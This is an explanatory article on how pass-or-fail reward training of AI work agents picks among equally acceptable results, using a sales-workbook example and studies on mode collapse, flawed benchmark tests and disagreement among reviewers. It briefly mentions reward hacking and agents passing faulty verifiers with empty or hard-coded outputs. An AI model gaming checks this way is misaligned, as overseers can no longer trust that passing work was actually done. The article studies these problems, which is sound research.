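# Conflicting stakeholder preferences among acceptable solutions in the training of AI work agents

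## Work agents, checkable results and the people who use them

A work agent is an AI system that carries out delegated tasks in a digital workspace and delivers a result, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a change to a program. Developers can train such an agent by letting it attempt a task many times and reinforcing the attempts that pass an automatic check. This method suits work whose outcome a program can test, for example by comparing the totals in a sales report with the invoices. But many different results can pass the same test, and the people who use, maintain or answer for the work may rank those results differently. An analyst may want a spreadsheet that she can extend next month, while an auditor may want one that nobody can alter after sign-off. If they still disagree after both have understood the task and looked carefully, training on a check of the totals will not teach the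 agent to prefer either version.

### The agent and its training

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, October 2026), a survey, describes delegated digital work through six elements. The model makes the decisions, and the harness is the software around it that supplies information, runs its tools and tracks progress. Together they make up the agent. The other four elements, the task, workspace, outcome and verification, define the work for which the agent is accountable. The survey's running example is a business report that an agent has to update, along with its source workbook and slides, when new data arrive. The definition also includes a system that only answers questions, provided someone delegates the answering and checks the answers. Stakeholders' preferences conflict more often when the agent produces a file or record that other people keep using.

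Those people are the stakeholders, meaning anyone whose interests the result affects. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on financial spreadsheets, describes a case where one workbook has to serve several groups. An analyst builds a financial model of a possible acquisition. Managers and vice-presidents review it, edit it and try other assumptions, and then the client's analysts and decision makers do the same.

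A verifier is a procedure, usually automatic, that checks whether a result meets the stated requirements. Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Spreadsheet-RL*, built one for spreadsheet work. They collected 5,928 tasks from a public Excel help forum, each with an instruction, one or more starting workbooks and a finished workbook as the answer key. The agent edits the file in real Excel over several turns. The verifier then recalculates the workbook and compares designated cells with the key, allowing a small tolerance for numbers. The reward is 1 if every designated cell matches, and 0 if any cell differs or the agent delivers no valid file.

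Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for acting, expressed as probabilities over possible actions or results. Asked to total a column, an agent might write a formula in seven attempts out of ten and type in the finished number in the other three. Training makes rewarded attempts more probable, and Chi and colleagues add a penalty for moving far from the reference policy, the model before this training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reinforces the attempts an automatic verifier accepts. In their experiment, better tools first raised a small open model's success on a standard set of 912 spreadsheet tasks from 12.0% to 19.3%, and RLVR then raised it to 23.4%. These figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence about the strongest agents, which build whole financial workbooks in Yen and colleagues' tests.

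### Why many results pass

The acceptable set contains all results that meet a task's requirements, whether or not a verifier recognises them. A faulty verifier can pass results from outside the set. Rana and Ivanov (2026), whose *Anchor* method builds business tasks together with their checks, cite a customer-service benchmark in which an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks because the verifier accepts empty responses. Yen and colleagues found an agent that added up the wrong run of quarters and reached the expected figure by luck. A faulty verifier can also reject acceptable results. For example, if it requires one formula, it will reject a correct total that the agent reached with another.

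Even after designers repair faults like these, the set of acceptable results will often still be large, because a request fixes some properties of the result and leaves others open. A requirement that the totals match the source files determines the numbers, but leaves open the format (a table or a chart, say), the structure (such as whether each region gets its own sheet) and the method. Yen and colleagues show a company's total expenses calculated with one enormous formula and with a chain of labelled steps, both of which give the same answer. Timing is often flexible within limits, as when a purchase order may go out on any day that still meets the delivery date.

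The person requesting work may not mention who will have to check or maintain it later. An enormous formula makes no further work for its builder, but a manager with ten minutes to check it will struggle. A quick repair to a program may pass every test but leave a colleague to untangle the code next year.

The requester can specify more, but only up to a point. Rana and Ivanov observe that designers who want easy verification drift towards over-constrained tasks with a single expected path, which makes the tasks less realistic. Similarly, a manager who had to specify every sheet, label and formula in advance would have done a good part of the job herself, and much of the value of delegating lies in leaving such things to someone else.

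### What builders of training tasks report

Companies that build training tasks have met this problem in practice. In 2026 Barber and Denain published interviews about reinforcement-learning environments in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI labs, nine in calls and nine in writing. These environments are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of Excel or a code repository, in which a model practises tasks and a grader checks its work. If the task is to show revenue by region in a pivot table, the grader might compare the output with a reference solution. If the task is to fix a bug in a program, the grader runs unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the program's behaviour.

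One researcher at a younger AI lab told Barber and Denain, "There's probably many solutions that pass the unit tests." The researcher added that some of those solutions are nicer because they make better engineering design trade-offs. Barber and Denain treat this as a difficulty for grading, since many coding tasks have no clear criterion beyond the tests.

This is one anonymous remark, and the interviews do not measure how often the problem matters. The interviewees worried far more about reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task. But the problem is likely to grow as demand shifts towards office work. Several interviewees described rising interest in workflows such as expense reports, customer records and slides made from a brief, and one founder expected these to "explode" because labs look for tasks that are both valuable and quantifiable. Little of what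 colleagues care about in a slide deck is quantifiable. Whoever writes the grader decides which properties count, and the usual price of a task, between $200 and $2,000, leaves little money for consulting future users.

The researcher's word "nicer" also doesn't specify for whom. If every competent engineer would choose the same repair, the tests are missing something that a better grader could check. But if the engineer who has to ship this week and the one who will maintain the code for years would choose different repairs, any new test would favor one engineer's preference over the other's.

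### Four situations that look alike

The verifier does not distinguish between acceptable results that earn the same reward, whatever people think of them. Such a tie can occur in four quite different situations, which call for different responses.

Sometimes everyone likes the acceptable results equally. Rana and Ivanov built 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in a working business system. In one of their examples, two customers each order ten units of a product, the warehouse holds five, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and lead time. The agent may buy from either supplier, give the stock to either customer and order on any schedule that meets both deadlines. The verifier accepts every plan that follows the rules at the lowest possible cost. If nobody cares which plan the agent picks, it can choose at random. But equal prices do not guarantee that people are indifferent.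 The practitioners who advised Rana and Ivanov also had secondary preferences, such as dealing with fewer vendors and consolidating orders, and a buyer with a long-standing relationship with one supplier would not see the two offers as equal.

Two solutions can also tie because the verifier does not check a merit or defect that stakeholders agree about. In a trading simulation of more than a thousand rows, Anthropic's Claude pasted finished numbers into the output columns where Yen and colleagues expected formulas. The numbers were right, so the workbook would have passed a comparison of values, but nobody could trace how the numbers were calculated or rerun the simulation with other inputs. The remedy is a better verifier. Yen and colleagues used a language model as a judge, with written criteria for accuracy, formulas and layout, and its verdicts on agents' workbooks matched 408 expert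 annotations 92% of the time. They concede that the weights they give the criteria are subjective. Finance professionals can agree that pasted numbers are a defect and still disagree about how much the defect should count against a well-presented, readable report.

Missing information about the task is a separate problem. Xu and colleagues describe a manager who knows which decision a report should support but not which records or analyses it needs. An agent could prepare several sound reports from different records, and neither choosing at random nor applying a stricter check would identify the useful one. Talking with the manager might, because the manager may have a clear preference once the agent has asked about the decision and explained what the records can show. This problem can arise even when no one disagrees.

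Preference conflict is disagreement about which acceptable result is better, and it persists even when every stakeholder understands the task and judges carefully. Xu and colleagues describe two analysts who study the same records but recommend different forecasts because they weigh uncertainty differently. Both forecasts may meet professional standards. Xu and colleagues conclude that when an agent stands in for a particular person, evaluators should score its faithfulness to that person's judgment separately from the quality of its work. The analysts' disagreement becomes a problem for training when only one forecast can go into the manager's report. More data might lead them to agree, but it may not if they differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Someone then has to make a choice that favours one analyst over the other.

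An apparent conflict may turn out to be a misunderstanding about the deadline, and a quality that seemed obviously desirable to a finance team may have critics in the legal department. Disagreement rates between raters can therefore mix error and confusion with real conflict.

### The monthly sales workbook

In an invented example of this conflict, an agent must produce a monthly sales workbook whose totals match the source files. Three results pass this check. Result A calculates every total with live formulas linked to the source data. Result B puts the totals in a dashboard of charts and headline figures. Result C contains fixed values and a change log that records each correction, its date and its author. Three stakeholders use the workbook, and the table shows the value of each result to each of them on a scale from 0 to 10.

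| Stakeholder | A: live formulas | B: dashboard | C: fixed values with change log |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Analyst | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Manager | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Auditor | 5 | 4 | 10 |

The analyst has to produce the same report next month. With A, she can load the new files and the formulas will produce the report. She can build on B, but she has to work around the charts, and with C she has to start again.

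The manager reads the workbook shortly before a meeting. B shows the answer on one screen. C is nearly as good for that purpose, because its figures are fixed and the manager can use the log to see why a number differs from last week's. In A, the manager has to search through sheets of formulas, where an accidental keystroke can change a total.

A year later, the auditor may have to establish what the company reported and who changed it. The auditor can find both directly in C. With A, the auditor can trace a total back to its source, but the total can change whenever someone edits the inputs. B hides most of the steps behind the charts, so it ranks last, just below A.

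So the analyst ranks the results A, B, C; the manager ranks them B, C, A; and the auditor ranks them C, A, B. Each result is one person's favourite and another's last choice. The numbers are made up and are assumed to be on comparable scales, so that a gain of three points means as much to the analyst as to the auditor. Any sum or average across the three people depends on that assumption, but the rankings do not.

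Finance specialists may object that C should never have passed. Readers of the acquisition models that Yen and colleagues study constantly change the assumptions, so fixed values defeat the purpose of the file. But the sales workbook records a closed month, its stated requirement concerns only the totals, and the log provides an audit trail. If the company required working formulas, C would be unacceptable, and the remaining disagreement would be about A and B.

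An agent might also combine the three, with formulas on one sheet, a dashboard on another and a locked copy on a third. If that satisfies everyone, the agent should do it. The example assumes it does not, because every extra part needs upkeep and the locked copy can come to differ from the live totals. It also treats the workbook as a shared deliverable, a result that several stakeholders must use in the same form, so the agent cannot send each of them a separate version. The verifier compares the totals with the source files, and A, B and C each earn a reward of 1.

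## How pass-or-fail training chooses among acceptable results

If a verifier wrongly required formulas in the sales workbook, it would reject the version the auditor prefers, and training would then steer the agent away from an acceptable result. The best figures on how often verifiers make this kind of error come from programming.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real faults in open-source programs. A model's repair passes if it satisfies unit tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that found flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working repairs. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*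 pointed to a possible strategic motive for retiring it, since a contaminated benchmark can make OpenAI's rivals look better than they are.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

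Some faults in the broken tasks made the verifier narrower than the acceptable set. Some tests enforced implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete repairs could pass. The engineers named insufficient coverage as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated review.

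According to OpenAI, the tests are strict because developers wrote them to confirm particular changes to a program, and benchmark builders later reused them to judge other people's solutions. Training tasks that come from similar repositories are likely to share this fault. It does more harm in training than on a benchmark, because wrongly rejecting a repair not only lowers the model's score but also makes the agent less likely to write such a repair again.

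### Adding a judge to the exact checks

A verifier for office work has to check more than a program can test exactly. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, introduces WorkForge, a system that builds office tasks from real files. It first extracts checkable facts from the files, then uses those facts to write both the task and its verifiers, so that no criterion depends on information missing from the files. WorkForge produced 16,665 tasks in 40 professional domains, with an average of 21.9 criteria per task.

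Programs check the exact criteria, such as a value in a cell, and the programmatic score is the share of these criteria that the result satisfies. A language model rates the result from 0 to 10 on each open-ended criterion, using a scoring guide for that criterion, and the semantic score is the average rating divided by 10.

The researchers then tested what each score contributes. They made three training sets of 1,000 attempts each from one pool of recorded attempts. Attempts in the first set had a semantic score of at least 0.7, those in the second had a programmatic score of at least 0.7, and those in the third had an average of the two scores of at least 0.7. The researchers fine-tuned a model on each set and evaluated it on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long autonomous tasks, and APEX-Agents, a test of professional work.

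| Selection of training attempts | Agents' Last Exam score | APEX-Agents score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Semantic score only | 15.62 | 11.18 |
| Programmatic score only | 14.89 | 10.92 |
| Average of both | 22.11 | 15.39 |

The most likely explanation is that each kind of check catches defects that the other misses. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning throughout, so this is evidence about choosing examples for a model to imitate, not about reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that experts did little to calibrate the verifiers.

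The combined check also leaves ties, since attempts that score 0.72 and 0.98 both enter the training set and count equally there. A perfect programmatic score can make up for a semantic score of 0.4, because their average still reaches the 0.7 needed to pass.

### Equal rewards with a penalty for leaving the reference policy

Suppose the verifier is sound and gives every acceptable result a reward of 1 and every other result 0. Let y stand for a result, r(y) for its reward, π(y) for the probability that the agent produces it, and π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference policy. A common training objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

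Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. β sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers want this penalty because a policy trained without it can drift far from the original model and exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward.

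At the best policy, moving a little probability from one result to another must gain nothing. That requires r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to have the same value for every result. Solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant", here the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a short proof that this maximum is unique. Dividing the formula for result A by the formula for result B removes the constant:

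π*(A)/π*(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If A and B both pass, their rewards are equal, so the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as before training.

For example, suppose the model before training produces workbook A with probability 0.5, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1, and fails with 0.2. As β goes to zero, the probability of failure also goes to zero, and the probabilities of A, B and C rise to 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. A is still five times as likely as C. The result is the same as sampling from the original model and discarding every failure. A positive β leaves some failures but keeps the same ratios among the passing results. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rarer solution more likely relative to a common one, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues stress on the project page for their work on KL penalties.

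In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), the same group, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, argues that this objective destroys variety by design. They find that weak penalties and equal rewards tend to make a single kind of result dominate the optimum. This is consistent with the preserved ratios, because a long result is a sequence of many small choices. If the reference policy favours one way of writing by 10% at each of a hundred steps, the advantage compounds to nearly 14,000 to one, and the optimum preserves that ratio too. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* points out, the penalty keeps every result possible if it was possible at the start, but the probability of a result could still fall to one in a billion.

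By contrast, a small difference in reward can override the original model's habits when β is low. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, if whoever writes the grader gives C a bonus of 0.01, perhaps for a tidy file name, the bonus multiplies C's odds against A by about 22,000. C would go from one fifth as likely as A to more than 4,000 times as likely.

### Equal rewards without the penalty

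Some developers leave out the penalty, and the ratios then change during training. The simplest model of this case gives each possible result y its own adjustable score z(y) and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, π(y) = exp(z(y))/Σ exp(z), where the sum runs over all results. Training raises or lowers the scores to increase the pass rate J, the total probability of the passing results.

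Raising the score of a passing result A increases the pass rate in proportion to π_A(1 − J). The factor π_A is there because a change in the score of a rare result moves little probability. The factor 1 − J is there because only probability taken from failures improves the pass rate. If each score moves at a speed equal to its effect on J, then z_A rises at the rate π_A(1 − J) and z_B at the rate π_B(1 − J). Since log(π_A/π_B) equals z_A − z_B, the logarithm of the ratio changes at the rate

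(π_A − π_B)(1 − J)

The more common passing result therefore becomes increasingly common relative to the rarer one as long as the agent still fails sometimes. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove a general version that allows unequal rewards.

In the workbook example, J starts at 0.8, so the logarithm of the ratio between A and B grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The last row of this table shows the result of following the equations until the agent passes 99% of the time.

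| Policy | A | B | C | Failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Optimum with penalty, β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Optimum with penalty, β near 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| No penalty, at a 99% pass rate | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

C has lost more than half its probability, although it earned full reward every time the agent produced it.

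Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable and that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward it. The first claim holds within their model, where the pass rate approaches 1 without ever reaching it, so the drift slows but never stops. The second needs qualifying, because the penalty changes the objective, and the optimum of the new objective keeps the original ratios among passing results. A language model also has shared parameters rather than a separate score for each result, so reinforcing one workbook with formulas may make other kinds of workbook more likely too.

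### Learning from groups of attempts

Actual training estimates these changes from a limited number of attempts. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task and compares each one with the group. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, write the signal for attempt i as

(R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

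where R_i is the attempt's reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive signal makes the attempt more probable and a negative one makes it less so.

In a group of eight workbooks where six pass, the mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing workbook gets a signal of about +0.58 and each failing one about −1.73. If four of the six passing workbooks are type A, one is type B and one is type C, type A is reinforced four times and types B and C once each.

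If all eight pass, the mean is 1 and every reward minus the mean is 0, so the group gives no training signal, whether it contains eight copies of A or a mixture. This happens to about 17% of groups of eight at a pass rate of 80%, and to about 92% at a pass rate of 99%. Once the agent almost always passes, training barely changes how often it produces each passing result. Lochab and colleagues show that this follows from the objective itself. Without a penalty, every policy that always passes is optimal, including one that always produces the same result and one that spreads its attempts evenly across passing results.

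A rare result can also drop out by chance. If C has a probability of 1%, a group of eight attempts contains it about 8% of the time, and training can't reinforce a result that isn't sampled. Lochab and colleagues tested the process in a small artificial setting with three correct outputs, where they could track every output's probability. The output that started with the highest probability came to dominate. When all outputs started with equal probabilities, random differences in the first samples, which GRPO then amplified, determined which one dominated.

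### How much variety training removes

The equations predict the direction of the effect, but experiments have to measure its size in a real language model. The difficulty is deciding when two correct answers are different. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark whose verifiers check whether an answer is correct and, if it is, identify which solution it represents. The tasks include colouring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic and writing short Python programs. The main measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same question represent different solutions. For the workbooks in the example, this probability falls from 0.53 before training to 0.27 after unpenalised training to a 99% pass rate.

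d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO and two related methods in five kinds of task. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, training reduced the variety of correct solutions. The sharpest drop was in Python. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after training with one of the methods it did so for as few as 22.

They also tested seven leading models without training them, and each model's correct answers clustered on very few solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems of medium difficulty eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained an average of only 1.16 different colourings. Even 512 attempts at Python problems with several hundred known solutions produced only one to four different solutions. These results are suggestive, but they do not show what caused the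 concentration, because they were not compared with results from the same models before reinforcement learning.

Most other studies measure variety indirectly with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a common pattern in which RLVR raises accuracy on a single attempt while pass@k for many attempts stagnates or falls below that of the original model. Training that removed useful alternatives would produce this pattern. But pass@k also rises when a model becomes more accurate, so a model can lose variety without its pass@k falling.

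Lochab and colleagues approached the question from the other side and changed the training. Their method, UCPO, gives extra reinforcement to correct answers that the model rarely produces. They compared it with GRPO on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO → UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO → UCPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.75% → 39.71% | 74.81% → 78.27% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.38% → 47.62% | 79.69% → 83.30% |
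| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.05% → 33.94% | 68.37% → 73.19% |

The two larger models did better when given many attempts and lost almost no single-attempt accuracy, so at least part of the concentration was not needed to get answers right. The smallest model's single-attempt accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

The KL penalty also works roughly as the theory suggests. When d'Aliberti and colleagues strengthened it, a small model kept more variety but solved fewer problems. Replay, which stores one example of each correct solution the model has found and trains on all of them equally often, worked better on average. But the penalty did better than replay in Python and in a task about choosing ingredients, where the original model already had a broad range of solutions.

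### Evidence for a smaller loss

Some experiments find smaller effects. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with six methods on 8,000 problems. They grouped correct solutions by mathematical strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which counts a rarely used strategy as less than a whole one. Depending on the method, the 3B model kept 83.7% to 99.9% of its original effective number, and the 7B model kept 85.9% to 96.2%. These losses are all much smaller than the drop in Python on ModeBench.

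Yu and colleagues also explain why falling entropy is an unreliable sign that a model has stopped exploring, although developers often use it as one. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next word or symbol, and it also falls when the model stops making mistakes or settles on one wording for each of several strategies. One of the six methods drove entropy almost to zero early in training. It also caused the largest loss of strategies in the study, but the models still kept about 84% and 86% of them.

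Differences between the two studies could explain much of the gap. Yu and colleagues went through their training problems once, while d'Aliberti and colleagues went through 384 problems eight times, which gives training more chances to reinforce a solution favoured early on. The studies also counted different things. The executable check used by d'Aliberti and colleagues separates two colourings of a graph that a mathematician might consider the same method, whereas Yu and colleagues relied on a model to judge whether solutions were valid. Yu and colleagues also ran each method only once, so small differences between their methods mean little.

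Other researchers report that RLVR can broaden what a model can do. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence on both sides. The advantage of trained models often shrinks when the original model gets the same number of attempts. But one project with long training, an explicit KL penalty and periodic resets reported solutions that its researchers could not get by sampling the original model. Another project rewarded unlikely correct answers and improved theorem proving when the model was allowed many attempts. Tu and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure and the number of attempts can reverse a study's result.

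These findings are compatible with a loss of variety among acceptable results. An agent may learn to produce workbooks it could not produce before and still produce each of them in only one way. The strength of this effect in office work is still unknown, because the diversity experiments used mathematics, puzzles and short programs.

### The source of the choice

If the agent in the workbook example ends up favouring live formulas, that is because the original model already wrote them half the time and training kept or enlarged that lead. Training doesn't use the ratings of the analyst, the manager or the auditor, so it would produce the same agent if the analyst and the auditor exchanged ratings. A different model might have favoured the dashboard. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models settle on different answers, so mixing answers from two models covers more solutions than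 either model does alone.

The original model's habits partly reflect what people want, because it learned from text and files that people made. But those files reflect the habits of people who make workbooks more than the needs of people who audit them, and people outside this company made them. Unpenalised training also exaggerates whatever pattern it starts with. In the example, it turns a lead of 2.5 to 1 for A over B into one of nearly 8 to 1, even though no one's opinion of either workbook has changed.

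The methods that protect variety don't take the stakeholders' preferences into account either. UCPO is designed to make all correct results equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues reach a similar target by raising the reward for good results that the reference policy rarely produces, which in the example means a bonus of about 1.6β for C over A. Both methods keep alternatives available for someone to choose from later. But d'Aliberti and colleagues caution that the number of solutions doesn't measure their worth. An agent that produced A, B and C equally often would also give the company a different kind of workbook from one month to the next, which none of the three stakeholders asked for.

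## How far people disagree about acceptable work

Pass-or-fail training settles on one acceptable result without input from the people who will use it. How much this matters depends on how often those people would have disagreed about which result to choose. Researchers have studied disagreement over program code, business proposals, crystals and the behaviour of AI co-workers, but most of their figures mix conflicting preferences with mistakes, poor work or missing information.

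### Changes that maintainers once accepted

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of how software maintainers judge code that has passed automated tests. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. METR recruited four, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, all open-source Python projects. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 265 of which had passed its tests. They decided whether to merge each change or request improvements, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

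METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. Some of these changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other parts of the program, so they were never acceptable solutions. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. If maintainers generally object to those faults, the tests are failing to measure part of the work's quality. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so current agents may do better.

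To estimate the noise, METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections may reflect disagreement between maintainers, but the study does not measure this directly because only one maintainer reviewed each change. Even for scikit-learn, which had two maintainers in the study, METR divided the changes between them at random. The projects' standards may also have changed since the original decisions, and a maintainer might now reject a change she once merged herself.

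The reviewers also worked without the automated tests and style checks that normally run on every change, because METR could not keep these checks active on old versions of the projects. METR told the reviewers that the changes had passed tests, but a careful reviewer might still have asked for improvements where she would normally have looked at the test output. Because the sample included only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 54% and 80%.

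On average, the reviewers rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to a version they would merge. METR takes these high ratings, together with the frequent refusals, as a sign that personal judgment plays a part in the last stage of review. That is plausible for matters such as naming and layout, but a reviewer who liked a change and could not run the usual checks would also rate it highly and refuse to merge it.

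### What lies behind a rejection

Developers' written replies give a better idea of why they reject something. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, 2026) collected 54,791 code review comments by AI agents in 342 Python projects. Developers left 15,652 of these unresolved and replied to only 1,056 of them. The researchers read 470 of the discussions and sorted them by the developer's response.

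| Developer's response to the AI reviewer | Discussions |
|---|---:|
| Accepted the comment or fixed the problem without marking it resolved | 114 |
| Called the suggestion incorrect | 67 |
| Cited project context that the agent could not see | 64 |
| Explained that the program was meant to behave this way | 37 |
| Wanted further discussion | 36 |
| Disagreed with the suggestion or thought it unnecessary | 27 |
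| Accepted the drawback as a trade-off | 19 |
| Stated a personal or team preference | 11 |
| Other, such as postponing or delegating the work | 95 |

Personal or team preference accounts for about 2% of the discussions. In one of them, a developer replied that the team had discussed the matter and preferred the program to stop with an error when a value was missing. That team had reached agreement, so the example shows people disagreeing with a machine's suggestion, not with each other. All 11 replies came from core developers, the most active fifth of contributors in each project. They may hold stronger views than occasional contributors or feel freer to state them.

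Some preferences were probably counted in other categories. For example, a developer who accepts slower code because it is easier to read has made a trade-off that a colleague might make differently. If every trade-off and plain disagreement were counted as a preference, preference's share would rise to about 12%. The researchers also could learn nothing from the 93% of unresolved comments that drew no reply. The study does show that wrong suggestions and missing information each account for far more of the recorded rejections than openly stated preference does.

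Maintainers also often reject code submitted by agents without saying why. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,262 changes in which six coding agents tried to make programs faster or less wasteful. Maintainers merged 57% of the closed changes and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections. The researchers then re-ran 23 rejected changes whose descriptions reported a measured improvement. They reproduced the improvement in only 6, although this was a small pilot with three runs per change, mostly on workloads that agents had built. Many of these rejections can therefore be explained without appealing to maintainers' taste.

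Acceptance was also an unreliable sign of quality. Of 30 merged changes that the researchers re-ran, 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. The maintainers' decisions were more closely related to their experience with the agent than to anything the researchers recorded about the content of the change. An agent's acceptance rate rose from 31–37% to 70% as its track record in a project improved. Agents with a good record may have submitted better changes in ways the researchers did not record. But two projects that want the same kind of code could also treat similar changes differently because only one has learned to trust the agent.

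Much apparent conflict could therefore come from poor work, reviewers who lacked information, or a failure to look closely, rather than from conflicting preferences. Based on the evidence from code review, these are better default explanations for a single rejection. But neither study collected independent judgments of the same work from several people, so they don't show how often two careful reviewers with all the information would disagree.

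### Experts who disagree with themselves

Careful people also change their minds. In Lin, Hirota and colleagues' *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), three language technology researchers and six people from the IT industry scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. The test set contained 438 proposals, and the experts scored each on six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. When they scored some of the proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point.

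Lin and colleagues do not say how many scores they compared, and these three percentages could come from a sample as small as eight. The result is still a useful warning that experts with identical standards can often disagree. If two such experts were each this inconsistent, they would score the same proposal differently about as often as one expert differs from herself, so a 60% disagreement rate between them would not be evidence that they wanted different things.

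Lin and colleagues do not report how often experts disagreed about the same proposal. They found that a language model imitated some experts much more easily than others, and inferred from this that the experts differ. Before any adaptation, a small model gave the same score as one expert 34% of the time and as another 2% of the time. Different standards could cause this gap, but so could different uses of the scale. A model that usually gives high scores will match a generous expert more often than a strict one, even if both experts rank the proposals in the same order.

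Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria. Adding these criteria to the background information used to adapt the model made it worse at imitating seven of the nine experts. The experts may rely on knowledge they cannot put into words, or they may have invented tidy reasons, since they wrote the criteria after the original scoring. In both cases, a company that asks its staff what they want from a workbook may get an answer that doesn't match how they judge actual workbooks.

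Chance variation can also come from the agent. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) rebuilt a pharmaceutical company's digital workplace from real company records. Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on real events. For each task, each expert independently chose the files an agent should receive, usually about nine out of hundreds. Three AI agents attempted the tasks, and graders checked their results against 72 criteria. Swapping one expert's files for the other's changed the share of criteria the agents met by an average of 6.6 percentage points, ranging from 1.2 to 13.3 points across tasks.

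Hua and Lian attribute this gap to different but reasonable choices by the experts. Yet the two experts chose exactly the same files for three of the eight tasks, and every task showed a gap of at least 1.2 points. Some of the variation must therefore come from the agents' runs or the grading, and most of it could. Each expert's selection produced about 54 pass-or-fail results per task, and agents passed about 77% of the time. If those results were independent, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 6.5 points. The results are not fully independent, so this comparison is rough, but the reported average is weak evidence that the experts' choices made a difference.

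Two of the second expert's selections also lacked necessary evidence, and the expert had to add a file to each. In one task, agents did worse with either expert's files than with everything the employee could see, possibly because both experts had left out related records. The study is better evidence of missing information than of preference conflict. The experts decided what an agent should know before it started, and nobody asked them which of two finished results they preferred.

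### Ten experts against one score

A materials science study shows how experts can disagree with an automatic score because of something they have in common. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026), ten researchers trained in materials science or physics judged the same 200 pairs of crystals. They saw a diagram of the energies that each crystal's electrons can have, and chose the crystal with the flatter band near a reference energy called the Fermi level. Flat bands there interest physicists because they strengthen the effect of interactions between electrons.

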